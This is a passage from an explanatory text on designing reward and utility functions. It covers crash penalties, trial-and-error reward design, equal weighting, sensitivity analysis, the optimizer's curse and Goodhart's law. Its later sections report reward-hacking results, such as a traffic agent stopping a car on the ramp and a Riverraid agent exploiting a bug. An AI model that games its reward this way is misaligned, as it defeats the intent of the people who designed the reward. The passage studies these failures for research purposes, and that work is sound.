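That result depends heavily on the time limit. With a 20-minute limit, sitting still would score −1,200, and the same function would rate driving higher even if about half of all trips ended in a crash. If staying parked scored zero, the car would never set off, because even a perfect trip has a negative score.

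For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of US drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more per kilometer than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate their rate when drunk. Under LeTS-Drive's function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers would still be acceptable, which implies that the estimate for the teenagers is about 2,000 km per collision. For the example function to set that standard, with one-kilometer trips and 100 points for arrival, its crash penalty would have to be about 200,000 instead of 10.

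A realistic collision penalty might stop an agent from learning, because a beginner crashes often and may find that staying still is safest, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. With the second method, the agent still finishes training under the intended reward.

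They suggest setting the true value by expressing every attribute in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, or $11.60 per micromort, while Nathwani's answers for Pathfinder implied $20 per micromort. Other attributes are harder to price, such as the fear a passenger feels when a car brakes late but safely.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

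Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. Its true score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it is not hungry.

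Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each person earned $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned $10 more.

The researchers used value iteration to find the best policy for each submitted function. They counted a function as valid if its best policy did as well on the true score as the best policy for the true score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions were valid. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% were, so 53% did not express the task correctly in at least one layout. The test did not use the participants' learning algorithms, so these failures came from the functions themselves.

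One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The walk there earns 0.3 a step, eating earns 1 a step for about ten steps until thirst returns, and the walk back earns −1 a step. Even if the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way to the food, the round trip averages about 0.13 a step, while staying at the water earns almost 0.3.

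Most participants (83%) chose their numbers this way, by ranking how good it was to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. If specialists overlook this when writing four numbers, other people reading a reward function will probably make the same mistake. Many functions were valid in one layout but not another, which also supports inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

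The experiment also tested whether people overfit their rewards by adjusting them to suit one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected function scored 138,092 over training with one of these algorithms, compared with 1,031 for the submitted function.

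The 68% figure is less worrying than the 53%. The threshold for "better" was 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Participants were also trying to do well with the algorithm they had chosen, so they had no reason to care about the others. The 68% figure does matter when researchers use one reward function to compare algorithms, because the comparison will tend to favor the algorithm the designer used when adjusting that function.

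Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence of overfitting by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same world. For each of several discount factors, they ranked the functions by the true score the agents earned during training. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Agents trained on one function earned roughly 5,000 to 20,000 points at 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. So seeing a reward function work well at one discount factor gives limited grounds for predicting what it will do at another.

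These results all come from a single toy world with a known true score. Driving and most other practical tasks have no agreed score, which makes a bad reward harder to detect. The available algorithms could all learn from the true score alone, but 97% of participants still shaped their rewards by adding hints.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do some of this trial and error. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model writes reward functions as code for simulated robots. A simulator trains an agent on each candidate, and the model revises the code using the training results. The Eureka paper describes this reward design as human-level. Later systems search differently, with RF-Agent exploring a tree of candidate functions and REvolve using human feedback to decide which ones to keep. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on finding rewards for behavior that users specify,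 cites several such systems, including one for Minecraft.

People still have to define success when the search for a reward is automated. Eureka compares its candidates using a measure of task performance that people supply, so if that measure leaves out an attribute, nothing in the search favors rewards that include it. Each candidate's score also depends on the algorithm used to train the agent. Booth and colleagues point out that automated methods usually choose a reward first and keep it fixed while tuning everything else, which may work poorly if the best reward depends on those other choices.

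Knox and colleagues expected all their checks except the one about trial and error to work on rewards learned from data, because the others do not depend on where a function came from. The same reasoning applies to reward code written by a language model. The preference and risk checks need only the total reward for three trips, so a person can run them on a generated function before any agent has trained on it.

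## Testing how much the exact weights matter

People who supply weights often get them somewhat wrong, and a designer needs to know when the errors matter. In the early 1970s, psychologists pointed out that many decision problems have a flat maximum, meaning that choices close to the best one score almost as well. In those problems, a moderate error in the numbers lowers the score only slightly. Whether a particular model has this property depends on its options. Analysts can check with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the numbers to see whether the recommendation changes.

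### Why the top of the curve is flat

Researchers who study perception often pay people for correct answers to get them to respond as accurately as they can. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) showed that such payments give people little reason to be precise. In one task, a subject sees two objects and says which is brighter, earning 1 cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. On each trial the subject has some probability q that the first object is brighter, and says "first" whenever q is above a cutoff p.

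Suppose that every value of q is equally likely. When q is above the cutoff, the subject wins q cents on average, and when it is below, 1 − q cents. Adding these up over all values of q gives the expected value of using the cutoff p:

EV(p) = (1 − p²)/2 + (p − p²/2) = 0.75 − (p − ½)².

The best cutoff is ½, which earns 0.75 cents a trial. A cutoff of ¼ earns 0.6875 cents, a loss of about 8%. The loss in cents is the square of the distance from the best cutoff, so a cutoff of ⅜, which is half as far off, loses only about 2%.

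The loss is a square because a wrong cutoff does harm in two ways, and both shrink as the error shrinks. A cutoff of ¼ leads to a different answer only when q is between ¼ and ½, which happens on a quarter of the trials. On those trials the two answers are close in value, and the wrong one costs a quarter of a cent on average. A quarter of a quarter is 0.0625 cents, the loss above. The curve has the same shape for any payoffs in this task. If the right answers earn a and d, the wrong ones earn b and c, and p* is the best cutoff, the loss is

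EV(p*) − EV(p) = ½ (a + d − b − c)(p − p*)².

Larger payments do not change the relative loss. If the experimenter pays 10 cents instead of 1, every cutoff earns ten times as much, and a cutoff of ¼ still loses 8%. The subject loses more money, however, so von Winterfeldt and Edwards still recommend larger payments. They also concede that 1% of a very large decision is a lot of money.

The percentage loss depends on where the scale's zero is. A subject who ignores the objects and guesses earns 0.5 cents a trial, so looking at them adds at most 0.25 cents, and a cutoff of ¼ loses a quarter of that gain. The zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so a designer can make a relative loss look as small as she likes by adding a large enough constant to every utility. Comparing the loss with the difference in utility between two options that people understand is more informative.

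### Weights as cutoffs

The delivery robot's breakage penalty works like the subject's cutoff. With a penalty of B, the planner takes the short route when the risk of breakage is below 3/B. If the correct penalty is 30, the planner should switch routes at a risk of 10%, but a designer who writes 20 makes it switch at 15%. Across corridors with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this error changes the route in one corridor in twenty and lowers the average score, measured with the correct penalty, from 6.15 to about 6.11. Writing 60 instead of 30 moves the cutoff to 5% and lowers the average score by the same amount.

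The worst corridors lose more than the average, and one with a risk just under 15% loses about 1.5 points out of 6. Where the maximum is flat, a small error in a weight loses little, but it can still change what the planner does, because an optimizer takes the highest-scoring option however narrow the margin. The planner's exact choice is therefore hardest to predict when the options score almost the same, which is also when a wrong prediction matters least.

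### Equal and random weights

Psychologists found something similar when they compared expert judgments with formulas that add up a few weighted variables. A formula fitted to an expert's own judgments usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had argued that this was because the formula kept the expert's sound principles and dropped the effects of boredom and headaches. For *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), a research assistant tested this explanation by building 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several datasets. The assistant fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a higher score always pointed toward the predicted outcome. On average, the random formulas predicted outcomes about as well as the ones fitted to experts, or better.

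Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarizes it. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual results, where 1 is perfect. "Fitted weights" are regression weights estimated on one set of cases and tested on another.

| What people predicted | Experts or other judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
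|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

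Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They must also beat the average random formula, because the equal-weight score is in effect the average of all the random formulas' scores, and averaging cancels their individual errors. In the ellipse study, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from products of its size, eccentricity and grayness, yet adding the three predicted that value very closely.

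Fitted weights were clearly best only in the first row, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 variables, too few students for stable estimates. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they beat equal weights on new cases. A blog post, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (Minimally Sufficient, 2018), gives the statistical reason: equal weights are somewhat wrong but never vary with the sample, which helps when data are few and noisy. The correlations in the first row are all low, so a flat maximum there means that many formulas were about equally poor.

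In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to explain the result with a theorem. Suppose k variables are independent and on a common scale, and each one's correct weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Giving every variable a weight of 0.5 then loses, on average, only a small part of the variance that the correct weights would explain. The loss per variable is the average squared error in its weight, so it grows with the square of the error, as in the brightness task. Wainer gives a total of k/96, but averaging the squared error over that range gives k/48, or about 2% per variable. The correction doubles the loss but doesn't change the conclusion much for two or three variables.

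### What equal weights leave to the designer

Someone still has to choose the variables and know which direction is better for each. Dawes argues that experts are good at this. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells another of Dawes's examples, a formula that subtracts how often a couple fights from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples, the difference was positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. When Dawes's group repeated the study with 27 people, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness, and neither rate alone predicted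 happiness significantly.

No choice of weights can make up for a missing attribute, such as the salt that Dantzig's diet program left out. The studies scored fixed lists of students, patients or ellipses, so they do not show how well equal weights work when a planner searches a very large set of options.

*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that when competing models perform about equally well, people who build decision aids can choose the one that is cheapest to develop and easiest to use. This applies to a planner only if that choice causes little loss in the decisions the planner will face, and the evidence so far is about predictions.

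### When options conflict

Predicting grades is an easy case for equal weights because the variables tend to rise together. A student with high test scores usually has good grades as well, so most weightings put the students in a similar order. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, objected that decisions are different because preferring an applicant with both better scores and better grades requires no formula. Once an analyst removes every option that another option beats or matches on all attributes, choosing among the rest means giving up some of one attribute to get more of another.

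McClelland worked out how closely equal weights would agree with a person's true weights. For two attributes with equal variance, a true weight of w on the first, and a correlation of r between the attributes, the two sets of scores have a correlation of

√{ [(1 + r)/2] / [1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w)] }.

If a utility function weights two attributes equally when one deserves three times the weight of the other, its scores correlate at 0.89 with the correctly weighted scores, provided the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. McClelland estimated that the attributes of options worth considering typically correlate between −0.7 and −1. If they correlate at −0.93, the correlation between the two sets of scores falls to about 0.35.

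But a planner needs to pick one good option rather than rank them all, and McClelland acknowledges that correlation is not strictly the right measure for that. The −0.93 comes from options along a quarter circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the utilities of the two attributes. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best point on the circle scores 0.79. Equal weights choose the point where both attributes are 0.71, which scores 0.71 under the true weights, about 11% less. This choice is much better than the low correlation suggests because the circle also has a flat maximum, so the score changes little near the best point.

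When the options lie along a straight line, x₁ + x₂ = 1, the best option under the same true weights is all of the first attribute and none of the second, worth 0.75. Equal weights score every option at 0.5, so the choice is arbitrary. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, the optimizer picks all of the second attribute, which is worth only 0.25 under the true weights. Changing each weight by 0.02, to 0.51 and 0.49, would have produced the best option.

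In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the bullets caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and ballistics experts rated the available ones on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it.

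Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, while McClelland points out that stopping power and safety were correlated at −0.98 across the bullets. The new bullet beat the old one on both, so the case for replacing the old one did not depend on the weights. But for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was at least as good on both attributes, and the choice among those eight did depend on the weights. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three attributes equally in effect gave safety two-thirds of the weight. If a designer had combined the risks into one attribute, equal weights would have given safety half.

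### Running a sensitivity analysis

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes one number and finds the value at which another option takes the lead. In the swing-weighting example, the patient's weights of 0.5 for pain, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for delay put treatment B ahead of treatment A. The analyst raises the weight on cost and reduces the other two in proportion, so that all three still sum to 1. Treatment A takes the lead when the weight on cost passes 0.36, which corresponds to the patient giving the cost swing 80 points instead of 60. If she might plausibly have said 80, the analyst should ask her about cost again.

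Errors that are harmless separately can matter together, so analysts also change two or more numbers at once. In this example the wait is the same for both treatments, and B scores higher whenever the weight on pain is more than 1.25 times the weight on cost. Lowering the weight on pain from 0.5 to 0.45 leaves B ahead, and so does raising the weight on cost from 0.3 to 0.36. With both changes, and the remaining 0.19 on delay, the two treatments tie.

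With more attributes, it is easier to draw many sets of weights at random and count how often each option wins. If every set of positive weights that sum to 1 is equally likely, A wins 56% of the time. If the analyst keeps only the sets that match the patient's ranking of pain above cost above delay, B wins 82% of the time. Knowing the order of her weights therefore removes much of the uncertainty about which option wins. These percentages depend on how the analyst draws the weights and are not the probability that a treatment is right for her.

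The same methods work for influence diagrams, but the analyst must solve the diagram again after each change and can also vary the probabilities. In Cooper's diagram, the best choice for a patient with the finding was Action 1. The table shows how much each number must change, with the others fixed, before the two actions tie.

| Number in the diagram | Current value | Value at which the actions tie |
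|---|---|---|
| Action 1, patient has the disease | 4 | 2 |
| Action 1, no disease | −1 | −4.2 |
| Action 2, patient has the disease | −3 | −1 |
| Action 2, no disease | 7 | 10.2 |
| Probability of disease before the finding | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The largest utility, 7, can rise by almost half without changing the decision, but a modest error in the probability of disease would reverse it. The utilities for a patient with the disease have less room to change together than separately. Lowering the 4 to 3 and raising the −3 to −2 is enough for a tie, while either one alone would have to change by 2.

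At the switching point the two options are equally good, and the loss from choosing the wrong one grows from zero as the true value moves past that point. A switch in the top option therefore does not show that the original recommendation was wrong, or that a wrong choice would matter much. If the treatment patient's correct weight on cost were 0.45, B would be worth 0.068 less to her than A on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst has to judge whether a difference of that size justifies asking more questions. The switching points also help readers predict what the program will recommend. If the other two weights keep their original ratio, it will recommend B whenever the weight on cost is below 0.36.

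Sensitivity analysis tests only the numbers in the model, so it cannot reveal a missing attribute. It is also harder to use when there are more than a few options. After each change to a weight, the analyst has to rerun the optimizer, and the new top-ranked option may be one that ranked far lower before or that nobody has examined.

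## Testing what a large search will find

Sensitivity analysis works on an existing list of options. Many planners build their own options by dividing a budget, adjusting a ventilator or planning a route, and there can be millions of possibilities. An error in the weights that does little harm on a short list can then do a great deal, because the optimizer keeps trading one attribute for another until it reaches an extreme optimum, a best choice at the edge of what is possible.

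### Dividing a week

Suppose the delivery robot has 100 working hours a week, which its planner divides between x hours of deliveries and y hours of cleaning the corridors. The laboratory's true utility is √x + √y, so each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before, and the best week is an even split. The designer has the right formula but the wrong weights, and the planner maximizes w√x + (1 − w)√y. At its best split, the ratio of the hours is the square of the ratio of the weights:

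x / y = [w / (1 − w)]².

| Stated weights (deliveries, cleaning) | Hours on each | True utility | Loss | Evenly split week worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50, 50 | 14.14 | 0 | 100 hours |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 69, 31 | 13.87 | 2% | 96 hours |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 94, 6 | 12.13 | 14% | 74 hours |
| 1, 0 (cleaning left out) | 100, 0 | 10.00 | 29% | 50 hours |

The choice of zero on the utility scale does not affect the last column. Leaving out cleaning does as much harm as cutting the week in half.

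The first error is harmless because true utility changes little near the even split. The second does worse than choosing a split at random, which gives an average true utility of 13.33 if every division of the 100 hours is equally likely. The planner falls below that average once the larger weight passes about 0.68.

The harm also depends on how quickly extra hours lose their value. If the true utility is log x + log y, each halving of the cleaning time lowers utility by the same amount. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then give a split of 80 and 20 hours, which is worth as much as an evenly split week of 80 hours. If cleaning is left out, it gets zero hours and the true utility is minus infinity, which is worse than any week with some cleaning. This utility function is unrealistic for clean corridors but close to realistic for a patient's oxygen.

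Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 divide the hours 80 to 20, as a reader might expect, if the utility function uses logarithms. The split is 94 to 6 with square roots and 100 to 0 with no diminishing returns.

### Choosing from a list

Now suppose the planner has to pick one of n ready-made plans instead of designing the week. Each plan has a score for deliveries and a score for cleaning, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true utility is the sum of the two scores, and the stated weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. By McClelland's formula, stated and true utility have a correlation of 0.86, so the plan with the highest stated utility has, on average, 86% of the true utility of the best plan on the list. That is 1.87 out of 2.18 with 10 plans and 3.93 out of 4.58 with 1,000. The share is the same for every n, although the absolute loss grows with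 n. If the stated utility leaves out cleaning altogether, the share is still 71%.

Both examples lose 14% at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the losses are measured from different baselines. On the list, the planner keeps 86% of what it could gain over a random pick. In the divided week, it does worse than a random split. This is because choosing a plan from the list for its high delivery score doesn't lower its cleaning score, which is still average on the whole, while every hour added to deliveries in the divided week is taken from cleaning. Searching a long list can therefore be safer than dividing a small budget.

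### The optimizer's curse

A planner's scores can also be wrong because its estimates are noisy, even if the weights are right. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even when no single estimate is biased.

Suppose two options have the same true value, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The planner picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, that estimate is too high three times in four, so it is too high by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 on average. If the two errors always match, the average overestimate is zero, so sharing assumptions between estimates reduces the overestimate.

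The disappointment grows with the number of options. For equally good options with independent normal errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in a simulation of three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, raising the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

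Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true value. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, and that estimate is right on average. The winner's true value can't exceed the best option's true value.

The curse mainly affects the score that the planner reports. If every estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse also affects which option the planner picks. Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose similar options average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error of 4, and another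 has an estimate of 8 with an error of 1. Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 6 and the second to 7.4, so the planner should take the second option.

Ben-Haim asks where those prior beliefs should come from, and there may be no good answer for an option unlike any people have seen. The remedy has held up, though. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's that overlapped with it and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the data.

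### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are seldom very large, but errors in a hand-written model can be, as with the vinegar in Dantzig's food table. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a data error that adds 20 standard deviations to its score. A list of 10 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan. A list of 10,000 has about ten, and the planner picks the best of them. That plan's true utility is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, no better than the planner would get by searching ten correctly scored plans. The best plan on the full list is about 3.9 above the mean.

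*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two ways that optimizing a proxy for a goal can go wrong. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the regressional form, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the option that scores highest tends to be worse than its score suggests, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal form, optimization moves outside the range where the correlation held, and there may be no warning of this while the optimization is weak.

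Whether a stronger search helps depends on how the errors in the utility function are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that when errors have long tails (very large values are rare but not extremely rare), further optimization can become useless or even harmful. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found a similar division for language models trained on rewards learned from human ratings. If the errors have light tails, loosening the limits on optimization can raise true utility as high as one likes, but if they have heavy tails, a model can earn an enormous reward and be no better than before training.

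This work often assumes that the error is independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the research behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, defends the assumption on the grounds that others had already covered goals that compete for the same resources. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it. In one of its cases, large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. Optimizing then drives the goal toward zero, and faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A designer who knows only that the errors are light-tailed therefore can't conclude that a large search is safe.

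### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied goals that compete for resources. In their model, a person cares about L attributes and gives a robot a stated utility that covers only some of them.

- True utility rises with every attribute, and stated utility rises with every attribute it covers.
- A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and lowering any attribute always frees room to raise another.
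- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot keeps improving the stated utility until it approaches the highest possible value.

The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

The lowest level may be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. It requires that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set, which means that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Any incomplete stated utility then leads the robot to a true utility of u or lower, however low u is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without this condition on the states, disaster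 is not guaranteed.

The robot's week fits this result. If the attributes are log x and log y, log y can fall without limit as the cleaning hours approach zero, so the loss has no bound. If they are √x and √y, neither can fall below zero, and the loss stops at 29%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends online content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, whose squares can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the stated utility lists only revenue and engagement, maximizing it sets each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a true utility of about 14.1. That is below the example's starting point, but the loss from the best state is again 29%. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires an attribute that can fall much lower than zero.

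The second assumption is the easiest to doubt. If an omitted attribute improves along with a listed one, leaving it out does little harm. For example, a robot that breaks less equipment may also deliver faster because it stops less often, in which case optimizing delivery time alone would also prevent some breakage.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection to the theorem, made by Neth in 2026. Neth argued that the model considers only stated utility functions that leave attributes out, when a designer could equally write one that includes every attribute in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues answer with a condition under which a function that depends on every attribute can still lead to catastrophe. The straight-line case, where weights of 0.49 and 0.51 picked the wrong end of the line, is a mild example of how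 that can happen.

They also prove a result for worlds with a finite number of states. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people rate no state a perfect 1. A function can then agree with people about every state but one and still lead a strong optimizer to the worst state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches:

| Setting of the two switches | People's utility | Stated utility |
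|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The theorem shows that such a function can pass a test of how often it agrees with people. It doesn't show how often a designer would write one, and few would give a crash a utility of 1.0. But it does matter for testing, because random checks can easily miss a single faulty entry. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so checking 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. Running the optimizer in simulation and looking at which setting it picks would find the faulty entry immediately.

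### Corners and edges in a Markov decision process

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward in an MDP can rise and then fall as an agent optimizes a flawed reward. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, and at least one corner is always optimal.

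In an invented example with two dimensions, a policy for the delivery robot can have any combination of deliveries and motor speed, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and a random policy scores 0 on both. The laboratory's true reward is deliveries minus half the motor speed, because fast motors are noisy. The designer has added a hint for speed, so the stated reward is deliveries plus 0.3 times the speed.

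An agent that follows the steepest increase in the stated reward raises deliveries to 1 and speed to 0.3, where it reaches the edge of the square. By then its true reward has risen from 0 to 0.85. It can't increase deliveries any further, but it can still increase the stated reward by going faster, so it moves along the edge to the corner where both are 1 and the true reward has fallen to 0.5. The best corner, with full deliveries and the slowest motor, has a true reward of 1.5.

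A planner that solves the problem exactly goes straight to the corner. Hints of 0.01 and 0.3 would send it to the same corner, while a penalty of 0.01 would send it to the best one. In an MDP, changing a weight often has no effect on the policy until the change moves the planner to a different corner.

To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, with pairs of random true and stated rewards at various distances apart. True reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the team sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's reward would fail. Drops were less common when the angle between the two rewards was small.

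The team also devised a rule that stops the optimization before the true reward could start to fall, provided the designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the stated and true rewards. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer's limit is smaller than the actual angle.

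### Experiments with misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested agents of different strengths on the same flawed rewards. They used four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed versions, nine in all. They trained neural networks on the flawed versions and scored the results by the true reward. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

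| Task | Flaw in the stated reward | Pan and colleagues' label | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Different measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |
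| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Different measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for movement too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Different measure | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Different measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in one of the four cases with a wrong weight and in four of the five others. Nine hand-made cases can't establish a rate, but the difference matches the robot's week example, where moderate errors in weights did less harm than leaving an attribute out. The Riverraid result also depends on how the researchers varied the agent's strength. When they trained an agent for longer on the reward that penalized movement too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

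The clearest sudden change came in the traffic task. The agent controlled one car that had to merge onto a highway, and the stated reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This let highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination. The reward function was the same throughout, so someone who had checked it against the smaller networks' behavior would have wrongly predicted that the larger ones would merge too.

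In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed strict rules before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the stated reward omitted. In Riverraid, some agents rewarded for surviving without shooting found an unforeseen optimum, a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

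The diabetes result depends on whose utility counts as true. The larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

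Checking that the stated and true rewards rise and fall together would have missed most of these failures. The two rewards did so in most of the cases, and the agents still exploited the difference. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A stated reward counts as a reasonable stand-in if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the stated reward gives a lower true reward than that ordinary policy.

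Their remedy is to penalize the agent for moving away from the ordinary policy, and they prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They tested it on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a language model. Penalizing differences in occupancy measure, which reflects the states the agent reaches, gave a higher true reward in every task than penalizing differences in action choices. The method needs an acceptable policy to start from, which a designer of a new kind of system may not have.

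### Portfolios

Investors have tested optimizers against a simple alternative on real data for decades. The standard method, mean-variance optimization, weighs a portfolio's expected return against its risk. Its utility function has only these two attributes, but the optimizer needs an estimate of every asset's return and of how each pair of assets moves together.

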